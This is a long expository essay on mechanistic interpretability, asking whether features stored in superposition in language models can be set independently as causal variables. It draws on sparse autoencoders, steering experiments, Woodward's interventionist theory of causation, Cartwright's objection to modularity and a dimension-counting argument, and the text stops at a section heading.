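# Whether features stored in superposition can be set independently as causal variables

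## Features, superposition and causal graphs over features

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Many of their explanations are causal graphs, whose nodes are features (properties of the input that the network represents internally) and whose arrows show which features affect which others. These graphs treat each feature as a causal variable that an experimenter could set to a chosen value while leaving the rest alone. It may not be possible to set features this way, because networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, in overlapping directions, and many combinations of features never arise on real inputs.

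### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called its activation. A list of m numbers is a vector, a point in a space of m dimensions, and features correspond to directions in that space. For example, early work on word vectors found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Gender and royalty therefore seem to have different directions.

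A feature is a property, such as "is written in French", that the network represents along some direction. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) splits this "linear representation hypothesis" into two claims: concepts combine by adding their vectors, and the intensity of a concept corresponds to the length of its vector.

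This is a working definition, and nobody has a better one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively preferred the third. Sharkey and colleagues (2025) still found satisfying formal definitions elusive. Some properties also do not fit a single direction. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cites the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle within a plane.

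A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. The idea was already some years old when Elhage and colleagues gave it its standard form by producing superposition in small networks trained to compress a list of feature values through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it.

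With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. When they were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. With each feature absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Features that are rarely active rarely interfere with each other, and a nonlinear step after the narrow layer can filter out much of the remaining interference. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses a version of the same toy model and puts the dividing line at the layer's width, m. Up to m represented features can have perpendicular directions, but beyond m some must overlap.

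How far this carries over to large models is less certain. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Shi and colleagues now count features as being in superposition when each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoding procedure recovers every feature's value to a stated accuracy. Researchers can check both conditions in a toy model because they chose its features. In a trained language model, they have to estimate what the features are, and the number of directions their tools return is not a count of the features in the network.

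### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for the estimate is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. Its first layer, the encoder, takes an activation x and produces a long list of numbers c, nearly all of them zero. Its second layer, the decoder, multiplies c by a matrix D whose columns f_1, f_2 and so on are the learned feature directions. Leaving aside a constant offset,

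x ≈ Dc = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + …

The columns make up the dictionary, and c_j, the coefficient of feature j, is how much of that feature's direction goes into the activation. Training rewards a close reconstruction from few nonzero coefficients. For example, *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses a dictionary of 65,536 directions halfway through Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and allows 20 nonzero coefficients at a time.

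The approximation leaves a significant error. Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting a dictionary of 16 million directions into GPT-4 reduced its predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers who want to study the effects of changing coefficients therefore often keep the error term, e = x − Dc. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes this error from the original input and holds it fixed, so that the network with its dictionary in place gives its original outputs until someone alters a coefficient.

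### Writing a feature and reading it back

Writing a feature into an activation and reading how much of it is there are separate operations, and much of the trouble with overlapping features comes from the difference. To write feature j, one adds some amount δ of its direction f_j to the activation x, giving x + δf_j. To read feature k, an encoder or a later layer takes the inner product of its own weights w_k with the activation, and the result, w_k · x, is the readout of feature k. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing the encoder of a sparse autoencoder as the detecting part and the decoder as the generating part.

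The effect of writing one feature on the readout of another follows in one line:

w_k · (x + δf_j) − w_k · x = δ (w_k · f_j)

For k different from j, this change is the interference of feature j with feature k. It does not depend on x, and it is zero only when w_k is perpendicular to f_j.

Suppose two features have directions of length one in a plane, 60 degrees apart, f_1 = (1, 0) and f_2 = (0.5, 0.87). Their inner product is cos 60° = 0.5. Each feature is read out along its own direction, so w_1 = f_1 and w_2 = f_2. Starting from an activation of zero, adding two units of feature 1 gives x = (2, 0). The readout of feature 1 is 2, as intended, but the readout of feature 2 is 1, even though none of feature 2 was added. Subtracting one unit of f_2 returns the readout of feature 2 to zero but also lowers the readout of feature 1 from 2 to 1.5.

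Interference also depends on the readout weights, which can differ from the feature directions. If w_2 is (0, 1.15) instead, it is perpendicular to f_1 and still returns 1 for each unit of f_2, so writing feature 1 no longer changes the readout of feature 2. But if w_1 still equals f_1, writing a unit of feature 2 still raises the readout of feature 1 by a half. One feature can therefore interfere with another without the reverse being true. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) make this point about sparse autoencoders in general in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. The effect of feature j on the encoder's score for feature i depends on w_i · f_j, which need not equal w_j · f_i. Correcting both readouts is easy with two features in two dimensions, but with more features than dimensions, no choice of weights removes the interference for every pair.

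The formula covers linear readouts, but real encoders add a nonlinear step, typically one that sets scores below some threshold to zero. A threshold of 1.2 would remove the stray readout of 1 in the example, but it would also remove a genuine activation of feature 2 at the same strength.

Trained models show signs of this kind of interference. *Steering* means adding a chosen amount of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares features that have few close neighbours in the dictionary with features in crowded regions. Steering a crowded feature also pushes along its neighbours' directions, and where the neighbours promote the same behaviour, such as refusing a request, a much smaller push is enough to produce it. Because the neighbours contribute to the effect, the experiment has not isolated the feature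 it was supposed to test. Such unintended effects, whether on other features or on unrelated behaviour, are called spillover.

### Three ways to intervene

Steering has two common forms, addition and clamping. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses addition, which adds a fixed multiple of a direction to the activation at every token. Clamping holds a feature's coefficient at a chosen value whatever the input. Addition shifts the feature's value but lets it keep varying with its usual causes, while clamping cuts it off from them, which is what an intervention means in the theory of causation.

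Ablation deletes a component, usually by setting its value to zero, to find out what stops working. Activation patching replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model completes "the capital of France is" with an activation patched in from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched component carries information about which country is in question. It need not carry the information that the answer should be a city, because both prompts share that.

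All three methods produce evidence about the effects of a particular change on particular prompts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If changing an activation makes a model refuse, the experimenter can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect would hold for a new kind of prompt. A causal graph expresses the stronger kind of claim, so it requires more justification.

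### Causal graphs over features

In a causal graph, nodes represent variables and arrows, or edges, represent direct influences between them. Each variable has a rule that determines its value from the values of the others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use these rules to define edges. Y has an arrow into X if changing Y alone changes X for at least one fixed setting of all the other variables. An intervention on X replaces its rule with a constant.

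*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is the AI company Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A review by the blogger ht0324 describes how the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activates features for "Dallas", then features for "Texas", and combines these with features for "capital" to output "Austin". This forms a graph with four nodes, with arrows from "Dallas" to "Texas", from "Texas" to "Austin" and from "capital" to "Austin".

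The arrows in the graph, and the absence of arrows, are predictions about what happens when features are changed. With "capital" held on, replacing "Texas" with "California" should change the answer to Sacramento. There is no arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin", so once "Texas" and "capital" are fixed, switching "Dallas" on or off should not change the answer. By the definition of an edge, this must hold for every setting of the other variables, including settings that ordinary sentences rarely produce, such as "Dallas" on, "Texas" off and "California" on.

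Graphs drawn from real dictionaries are far larger. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes how to build a common kind, the sparse feature circuit. The researcher rewrites the model's activations as dictionary features and estimates each feature's indirect effect, which is the change in a score of the model's output when the feature is set to a new value. Features with a large enough effect become nodes, and an analysis of their connections supplies the edges. Computing every effect exactly would require a separate run of the model for each feature, so researchers use a faster approximation based on gradients. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* the dictionaries for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B offered 425,984 candidate features, of which some 10,700 to 31,100 received a nonzero score on a given example. Anthropic published a related method, attribution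 graphs, in March 2025. These graphs trace "the chain of intermediate steps" from one prompt to its output, in the company's words as quoted by Willison in *27th March 2025* (2025).

### Two reasons for doubt

A causal graph assumes that its variables can take any combination of their values and that each can be set without disturbing the others. Features in superposition could violate this assumption for two independent reasons.

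The first is overlapping directions. As in the 60-degree example, setting one feature may move another, and setting the second back may move the first. Whether this happens depends on how the network has arranged its features and how its later layers read them. Geiger and colleagues count perpendicular directions as separable components with distinct mechanisms, which an experimenter can set in any order with the same result, but the order may matter when directions overlap.

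The second is that some combinations of features never occur, because of how the world is and how text describes it. Dallas is in Texas, so the "Dallas" feature is rarely active when "California" is on and "Texas" is off. Even if the directions for all three were exactly perpendicular, training would still not have shaped the network's response to that combination. Conversely, two features whose directions overlap strongly may be active together in thousands of sentences.

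Costa and Tolooshams combine both factors in a measure called "effective interference", which is the overlap between two features' directions multiplied by how often the features are active together and how strong they are at those times. A pair that overlaps heavily but is never active together scores zero. Its overlap doesn't affect the network's ordinary operation, but it does matter when an experimenter switches both features on.

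Some evidence suggests that features which look separate do not always act separately. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and studied how two language models represented them. Most dictionary features tracked only one of the four concepts, but steering the best feature for one concept often changed several, even though the effects of steering two features barely interacted. A causal graph needs features that each track one concept and change only that concept when steered. Features stored in superposition can be used as causal variables only if they come close enough to this, given that their directions overlap and some combinations of features never occur.

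## Why causal graphs need variables that can be set independently

The interventionist theory of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), requires that an experimenter be able to set causal variables independently. According to this theory, X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. Interpretability researchers rely on this idea when they clamp or ablate a feature and watch what the model does. Geiger and colleagues define an edge much as Woodward defines a direct cause.

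### Direct causes

Woodward defines X as a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y while all the other variables stay fixed at some value. The "other variables" are those in the chosen model, so adding a variable to the model can turn a direct cause into an indirect one. The definition concerns how variables depend on each other in general, not whether one event caused another on a particular occasion.

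The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions that a change to X must meet to count as an intervention for testing whether X causes Y. The intervention must alone determine the value of X, overriding X's usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and it must not result from anything that does. It must also leave Y's other causes unchanged, except those that lie between X and Y. Giving patients a drug can fail as an intervention because treatment makes them hopeful and hope speeds recovery, even if the drug does nothing. Steering a feature fails in the same way if it also changes a second feature that affects the output.

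Holding the other variables fixed matters because effects can cancel. Suppose X affects Y directly and also through Z:

Z = 2X
Y = 2X − Z

Raising X by 1 raises Z by 2 and leaves Y unchanged, so an experimenter who changes only X will see no effect on Y. If she also holds Z at zero, raising X by 1 raises Y by 2, which shows that X is a direct cause of Y. This test requires two separate interventions, and the one on Z must stop X from affecting Z. If she could not set X and Z independently, Y would never change, and she could not distinguish this system from one in which neither variable affects Y.

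Geneticists run experiments of this kind when one group of genes produces a trait and a second group takes over if the first fails. Disabling only the first group doesn't change the trait, so they have to keep the second inactive while they vary the first.

### When the other variables will not stay fixed

Woodward's definition gives no useful answer if nobody can hold the other variables fixed. Baumgartner shows in *The Logical Form of Interventionism* that the definition's implications in that case depend on how one reads "when" in Woodward's phrase "when one holds fixed at some value all other variables".

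If "when" introduces an if–then statement, the causal claim is automatically true, because a conditional with an impossible "if" part is always true. A single variable that cannot be held fixed would then make X a direct cause of Y for any X and Y. On the loosest version of this reading, every variable would also cause itself, since it is impossible to intervene on a variable with respect to itself.

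Baumgartner thinks that in 2003 Woodward used "when" to mean "and", so that a causal claim is true only if it is possible for the intervention to happen, the other variables to stay fixed and Y to change, all together. The claim is then false whenever the other variables cannot stay fixed during the intervention. By 2008 Woodward held instead that such a claim is neither true nor false but lacks a clear sense. Baumgartner notes that this could mean that there is no fact of the matter or only that interventionism cannot settle whether the claim is true, and he thinks Woodward favours the first reading.

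The graph of the Dallas question has an arrow from "Texas" to "Austin". If no one could change "Texas" while holding "Dallas" fixed, the arrow would be trivially true, false or meaningless, depending on the reading, and we would learn nothing from it about how the network works. The same problem underlies a long debate over whether mental states can be causes, since they depend on brain states. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) replies that his critics hold the wrong things fixed.

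### Three versions of the condition

The definition requires what Baumgartner calls *fixability*. For a given pair of variables X and Y, the experimenter must be able to change X while every other variable except Y stays at some fixed value. One such set of fixed values is enough to establish an arrow.

Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, generalises this to whole models. He argues that a model can support a real test of direct causation for every pair of its variables only if independent interventions can set every proper subset of the variables to every combination of their possible values. He calls this condition *independent manipulability*. It is limited to proper subsets, which leave out at least one variable, because the effect has to remain free to respond.

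In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward restates *independent fixability*, a condition he had defended in 2015. It requires that independent interventions can set each variable to any of its individually possible values "concurrently with each of the other variables" being set to any of theirs.

| Version | Variables set together | Values required | Sense of "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixability (Baumgartner) | All except the effect under test | At least one setting of the others | Left open |
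| Independent manipulability (Weslake) | Any selection short of the whole set | Every combination | At least metaphysical |
| Independent fixability (Woodward) | The whole set | Every combination | Whatever logic, mathematics, meaning and the structure of the theory allow |

McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, treats the last two as names for one condition. A set of variables rarely passes one test and fails the other, but it can. An example is a set of three on/off variables, the third of which is defined to be on when exactly one of the other two is on. Any two of them can take all four of their combinations, so the set passes Weslake's test, but the three together can take only four of their eight combinations, so it fails Woodward's.

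The variables in a causal graph must be settable in every combination because of the arrows the graph leaves out. An arrow from X to Y requires only one setting of the other variables in which changing X changes Y, but a missing arrow implies that changing X makes no difference to Y under any setting of the others. With four on/off variables, there are four such settings for each pair, and with 50 there are 2^48, or about 280 trillion. Nobody has to run all those experiments, but each has to be possible, or part of what the missing arrow implies has no meaning. Most pairs of features in a readable graph have no arrow between them, so much of what the graph implies depends on these combinations being possible.

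### What "possible" means

These conditions are easier to meet than they look, because a combination of values can count as possible even if no one could produce it. In Weslake's version, the combination must be at least metaphysically possible, which roughly means that the natures of the things involved don't rule it out, though the laws of nature might.

In one of Woodward's examples, saying "hello" loudly and not saying "hello" is an impossible combination because of what the words mean, so variables for the two cannot stand in a causal relation. In another, a particle's position and momentum count as independently settable, even though momentum depends on how fast position changes, because mechanics treats them as separate coordinates of the particle's state. They would still count if the dynamics of a system never allowed certain combinations of them, because Woodward explicitly does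 not restrict "possible" to what is causally possible.

The moon's pull on the tides is a harder case. Any physical process that moved the moon, such as the approach of another massive body, might also disturb the tides directly, so perhaps a clean intervention is impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward answers that Newtonian theory still determines what such an intervention would do, and that this is enough. Others drop the requirement that an intervention be possible and just set the variable to a new value in the equations. According to the encyclopedia's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, the philosopher Alexander Reutlinger argues that this bare "setting" does everything Woodward's interventions do, at least as well.

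Metaphysical possibility is therefore a weaker requirement than practical possibility, and a set of variables can satisfy Weslake's condition even if no laboratory could produce most of the combinations. An experiment that sets two variables separately is more convincing, because it shows that this can be done. In the mid-twentieth century, Hodgkin and Huxley studied nerve cells with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage across the cell's membrane at a chosen level whatever the channels in the membrane are doing. Other methods alter the channels while the clamp holds the voltage. Woodward thinks this settles that voltage and channel behaviour are distinct variables, without any need for "questionable judgments about non-causal forms of possibility".

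Neural networks are in some ways easier to work with than nerve cells, since a researcher can overwrite an activation with any list of numbers. Setting "Dallas" on, "Texas" off and "California" on is odd but logically possible, so Woodward's criterion does not rule it out. A mathematical relation between the readouts would be a more serious problem. If the readout of one feature were always the sum of two others, for example, no activation could produce a combination that broke this relation.

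What counts as possible also depends on what one is willing to vary. McDonald describes a railway line that splits into two tracks. With only one train, the tracks cannot both be occupied, so "left track occupied" and "right track occupied" are not independent variables. If there could have been a second train, they are. McDonald concludes that a model is accurate only relative to a choice of background possibilities. For features, one can consider only the activations that ordinary text produces or all the activations that a researcher could write in. Two features might be independent across all the activations a researcher could write in but not across those that ordinary text produces.

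### Ambiguous manipulations

Variables can also be unsuitable for a causal graph when one of them is made out of others. The standard example is total cholesterol, the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines a trial that uses diet to keep total cholesterol high in one group and medium in another, and finds that the medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. This result does not reveal the effect of total cholesterol, because a medium total can consist of medium amounts of both or of high LDL and low HDL, and these mixtures have different effects.

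Suppose, for simplicity, that each unit of LDL adds one point of risk and each unit of HDL removes one. A total cholesterol of 200 then adds 100 points if it consists of 150 LDL and 50 HDL, but none if it consists of 100 of each. "Set total cholesterol to 200" is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, meaning that it can be carried out in several ways with different results. Randomising the patients does not remove the ambiguity, because it does not come from a hidden common cause.

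It might seem that the experimenter could remove the ambiguity by holding HDL fixed while she changes the total. But with HDL fixed, the only way to raise the total is to raise LDL, so she is now intervening on LDL under another name. The total and its two components cannot all belong to one causal model, because any two of them determine the third. Dong's remedy is to drop the total and use LDL and HDL as the variables. (Another approach is to keep all three and write the constraint into the model.)

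Some combined variables are acceptable. Many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, but almost all of them have the same effect on its pressure, so it rarely matters which one the experimenter produces. Dong also allows some ambiguity when a coarse variable is easier to measure or covers more cases. And a variable can be ambiguous for one effect but not another, so total cholesterol might still be a good variable for some other health outcome.

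An instruction to set a feature's readout can be ambiguous in the same way. In the earlier example, two feature directions are 60 degrees apart, and each feature is read out along its own direction. Writing either two units of feature 1 or four units of feature 2 brings the readout of feature 1 to 2. The readout of feature 2 is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so a later layer that uses both readouts may respond differently. "Set feature 1 to 2" has a definite effect only if the researcher also specifies what to write into the activation or what the other readouts should be.

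Dong allows for non-ideal interventions. An intervention that shifts a variable without cutting it off from its usual causes can still identify an effect if the researcher knows enough about the rest of the system. This helps steering by addition, but not if the effect is ambiguous.

### Independence as one criterion among several

In his work on choosing variables, Woodward favours variables that can be set independently, enter into stable relationships, have specific effects and give graphs with few arrows. Other things being equal, he also prefers variables that people can actually measure and manipulate. He thinks this preference is reasonable, though critics might call it anthropocentric, because scientists learn about causes by manipulating and measuring variables. A variable that nobody can manipulate in practice can still belong in a causal model, provided it is possible for it to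 be set separately from the others.

The philosopher David Danks suggested to Woodward a way to test for independent manipulation without an experiment. In many causal models, each variable has its own noise term, which stands for influences that the model leaves out. Danks proposed choosing variables whose noise terms are roughly statistically independent of one another, and perhaps also of the other variables in the same equation. Random variation then changes each variable separately, as an experimenter would. Some machine-learning methods for inferring causes from observations already use this independence. Unlike metaphysical possibility, independence of noise comes in degrees, so a set of variables can satisfy it approximately.

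### Cartwright's objection

Danks's proposal suits systems in which each variable has some source of variation of its own. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that many causal systems are not like that. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, discusses the assumption that each effect in a system can take any value in its range whatever values the other effects take. One way to secure this is to suppose that the law governing one effect could change while all the others stayed the same. Cartwright leaves that aside and examines the idea that each effect has a cause all its own. For a simple linear system, the equations look like this:

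x_1 = u_1
x_2 = a·x_1 + u_2
x_3 = b·x_1 + c·x_2 + u_3

The u terms are the private causes, which vary independently and are never always zero. Shifting u_2 alone changes x_2 and then whatever x_2 affects, so an experimenter can measure the strength of each connection. Cartwright proves that in such a system, a true regression equation gives the correct causes and strengths if and only if it predicts the differences that these separate shifts produce. She calls such systems "epistemically convenient" and denies that they are generally found in the world.

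Cartwright's main counterexample is a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves forward, pushing the rack open and breaking the electrical circuit. The lever causes the rack to move, but the rack is bolted to the lever and has to move exactly as the lever moves it, so no separate cause can move the rack alone. Cartwright argues that the bolts don't count as such a cause, because they are part of what makes the machine a toaster of this design. They explain why its causal laws hold, but are not a further cause operating under those laws.

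She finds two other consequences of modularity odd. Whether C causes E would depend on how C comes about, though one would expect it to depend on the relation between C and E. It would also be impossible to build a bomb that nobody can defuse, or a mechanism sealed in a vacuum so that no one can reach one part without affecting all the others. If such a device existed, a defender of modularity would have to say nothing inside it causes anything.

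Cartwright also denies that experimenters need private causes. Suppose an experimenter can shift some factor u, where each unit of u raises x_1 by b and each unit of x_1 raises the outcome by c. If u also affects the outcome by other routes, with a total effect of r per unit, then

change in outcome per unit of u = b·c + r

To find c, the experimenter has to know r. Zero is a convenient value, but any value works as long as she knows it. In medical trials, for example, researchers account for the psychological effect of taking a drug by giving the control group a dummy treatment with the same effect and comparing the results. They don't have to find a way to give the drug without that effect.

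By this argument, a researcher can subtract the effect of spillover if writing one feature always moves a second by a known amount and she knows how that movement changes the output. But Cartwright's algebra assumes a linear system, and the later layers of a network are not linear. The effect of the spillover may therefore depend on which other features are active, and the researcher would then need to know r separately for each combination of active features.

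The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who later defended a version of modularity with Woodward, had already argued for it by pointing out that what people call "the cause" is rarely the complete cause, which also includes helpful conditions and the absence of disturbances. Two effects may share the lever, but they are unlikely to share everything else. Cartwright answers that disturbances usually break the connection between cause and effect, whereas modularity requires something that adjusts the effect smoothly through its whole range. It is also unclear whether the helpful conditions vary independently. The bolts are always in place in toasters built to the design, and although some will be missing in toasters from a real factory, those faults may well occur together. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that without modularity, statements about what would have happened are ambiguous. Cartwright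 replies that any rule that always gives a yes-or-no answer would remove the ambiguity, and that Pearl's is only one such rule.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Hausman and Woodward's case for modularity is part of their defence of the causal Markov condition, a principle behind many methods for inferring causes from statistics. The condition implies that, given the values of its direct causes, a variable is statistically independent of everything except its own effects. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), they argued that anyone who thinks of causes as means of controlling their effects is already committed to this condition. Cartwright objected that their proof was invalid. She added that its premise was only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain test, which is weaker than the claim that every cause offers a way of controlling its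 effect.

Hausman and Woodward replied in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), where they acknowledged "some gaps and difficulties" in their argument and reconstructed it. They also questioned Cartwright's claim that the Markov condition typically fails when causes act indeterministically. They said some of her other criticisms had not persuaded them, but they limited the paper to these two points, leaving their broader disagreement about causation and manipulation unsettled.

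Both sides can accept that causal claims are easy to test when variables can be set separately. They disagree about whether a relation can be causal when variables can't be set this way. Woodward can answer the toaster example by using "possible" in a broad sense, since someone could unbolt the rack and move it by hand. Cartwright can respond that this person is no longer studying the same toaster, because its causal laws held only while the bolts were in place. The same disagreement arises when a researcher forces a network into a combination of features that no input produces. On Woodward's view, the network's response is evidence about the causal relations among its features. Cartwright's view leaves open that the intervention has created a different system, with different causal laws from the original network.

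## The case against: more features than dimensions

Woodward's broad sense of "possible" includes combinations of values that no experimenter could produce, but excludes mathematically impossible ones. When a network reads more features from an activation than the activation has dimensions, some combinations of feature values are mathematically impossible. This is the strictest argument against using features in superposition as causal variables, because it holds regardless of what the network has learned.

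### The dimension argument

Suppose an activation x has m dimensions and n features are read from it, with n greater than m. The readout of feature k is r_k = w_k · x, so the full list of readouts is

r = Wx

where W is a matrix with n rows, one for each feature's weights, and m columns. Pick m features whose weights are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Choosing values for their readouts gives m equations in the m unknown entries of x. These equations have exactly one solution, and that solution determines every other readout. A researcher can therefore choose at most m readouts freely, and the other n − m follow. (If W has fewer than m independent rows, even fewer are free.) The achievable lists of readouts form a flat sheet of at most m dimensions inside a space of n dimensions. Adding a constant to each readout moves the sheet but does not widen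 it.

Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionary that Miller and colleagues used for it has 65,536 directions. If a researcher reads every feature linearly, at least 63,232 of the readouts depend entirely on the rest.

When n features share m dimensions and n is greater than m, no linear readout can recover every combination of feature values. In the theoretical model of Miller and colleagues, a list of intended feature values z produces the activation Dz, and reading it along the same directions returns DᵀDz. The returned values match the intended ones for every z only if DᵀD is the identity matrix, which is impossible because the identity has rank n and DᵀD has rank at most m. Shi and colleagues show that the same limit applies when the readout weights differ from the feature directions. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², the total squared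 error of any linear readout is at least (n − m)σ². For five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane, reading each along its own direction gives an error of 7.5σ², and the best possible weights reduce it to 3σ².

### Three directions in a plane

Shi and colleagues illustrate the problem with three feature directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

f_1 = (1, 0), f_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), f_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

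The three feature directions f_1, f_2 and f_3 add up to zero. If each feature is read along its own direction, the readouts of any activation x also add up to zero, since (f_1 + f_2 + f_3) · x = 0. If a researcher sets the readout of feature 1 to 3 and that of feature 2 to 1, the readout of feature 3 must be −4.

| Coefficients written | Activation | Raw readouts | Features with a readout above zero |
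|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | None |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 1 and 2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | None |

In the first two rows, an encoder that sets negative readouts to zero removes the two stray values of −0.5 and recovers feature 1 exactly. In the third row, both features read at half strength, but the researcher can correct this by writing two units of each instead of one.

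The last row has no such correction. Writing one unit of all three features, or a hundred units of each, gives the same activation as writing none, so no decoder can tell these cases apart. The three directions are already spread as far apart as a plane allows, so the problem does not come from a poor arrangement.

### Encoders with thresholds

The argument relies on linearity, but the encoder of a sparse autoencoder is not linear as a whole. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) analyses three common kinds of encoder. A ReLU encoder sets negative scores to zero, a JumpReLU encoder sets scores below a chosen threshold to zero, and a TopK encoder keeps only the K largest scores. Each divides the space of activations into regions according to which features are on. Within a region, the encoder passes on the scores of the features that are on and returns zero for the others, so it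 is linear apart from a constant.

The feature values that come from one region therefore form a flat piece of at most m dimensions, or fewer if fewer than m features are on. There are finitely many regions, so the achievable values form finitely many such pieces, which together have no volume in the full n-dimensional space. A list of n feature values picked at random from that space would almost certainly not be achievable.

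In the three-direction example, the ReLU encoder can return (a, b, 0), (a, 0, b) or (0, a, b) for any non-negative a and b. These values form three quarter-planes that meet like the floor and two walls in the corner of a room. This folding lets features 1 and 2 take any non-negative strengths while feature 3 stays at zero, but the encoder cannot return a value with all three features on.

An unusual enough decoder could get around the dimension argument if activations had unlimited precision, because a single number with endless digits can store any amount of information. Shi and colleagues note that a finite number of dimensions limits the number of distinguishable messages only once the precision is specified. Real activations have limited precision. If each of Gemma's 2,304 numbers takes 16 bits, a common format, an activation holds 36,864 bits, which is too few for any decoder to distinguish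 every on/off combination of 65,536 features.

### Counting the on/off patterns

Many causal graphs only require their features to be on or off, which is less demanding than setting exact values. A threshold on one feature's readout divides the activation space with a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the feature is on to one side of it. Each achievable pattern of on and off features corresponds to a region between the hyperplanes, so n features cannot have more patterns than the maximum number of regions n hyperplanes can create.

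A paper on models of memory, *Intrinsic Associative Memory on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026), includes a short proof of the maximum. Call it R(n, m). When the last hyperplane is added, the other n − 1 divide it into at most R(n − 1, m − 1) pieces, and each piece splits at most one existing region in two. Therefore

R(n, m) ≤ R(n − 1, m) + R(n − 1, m − 1)

Working upwards from small cases gives

R(n, m) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)

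where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Continuing the sum as far as C(n, n) would give 2^n, the number of all conceivable patterns. Since the sum stops at m, some patterns are out of reach whenever n is greater than m.

Three lines in a plane make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, so at least one of the eight patterns is missing. In the three-direction example with thresholds at or just above zero, the missing pattern is "all on", because three numbers that add up to zero cannot all be positive. Moving the thresholds slightly below zero only changes which pattern is missing. "All on" becomes possible, since all three readouts are zero at the origin, but "all off" becomes impossible, because the readouts cannot all be negative either.

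The proportion of unachievable patterns grows quickly. With 22 features in 8 dimensions, at most 600,370 of 4,194,304 patterns are achievable, or about one in seven. With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, fewer than 2^14,400 of the 2^65,536 patterns are achievable.

Some of the missing patterns can matter in practice. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) studied classifiers that attach many labels to one input. The last layer of such a classifier applies a threshold to each of n readouts from m dimensions, so it has the same geometry. They trained one with 50 dimensions to assign 8,921 codes for medical findings to hospital notes. No input could make it output a particular combination of seven codes that occurred in the test data. With more than 200 dimensions, their classifiers could output every combination in the test sets of all three datasets. These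 are combinations of output labels, not of features in the middle of a language model.

### Checking the formal condition

A model whose only variables are the three readouts in the plane passes Weslake's test, which covers only proper subsets of the variables. The largest proper subsets are pairs, and a researcher can set any two readouts freely because their directions are linearly independent. The model fails Woodward's version of the test, which covers all three readouts together.

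But a graph with only these three readouts would be of little use, because researchers want to know what the features do. Once they add an output, such as the probability of the next word, the three readouts become a proper subset of the four variables. Weslake's test then requires the readouts to take every combination of values, which they cannot do. In general, a graph over linear readouts of one m-dimensional activation can pass the test with at most m + 1 features if it has no output, and at most m if it has one. A dictionary with 28 times as many directions as dimensions fails with or without an output.

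The argument assumes that the network's weights are fixed. With different weights, the three readouts might not add up to zero, so someone who also considers other possible networks could still call the readouts independent. But changing the weights changes the machine, like unbolting the rack in Cartwright's toaster.

Another option is to intervene later. If the next layer computes each readout as a separate number, a researcher can overwrite those numbers one at a time. But this changes only what that layer receives. The feature keeps its old value in the activation, and other parts of the network still read it from there.

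### Writing in any coefficients

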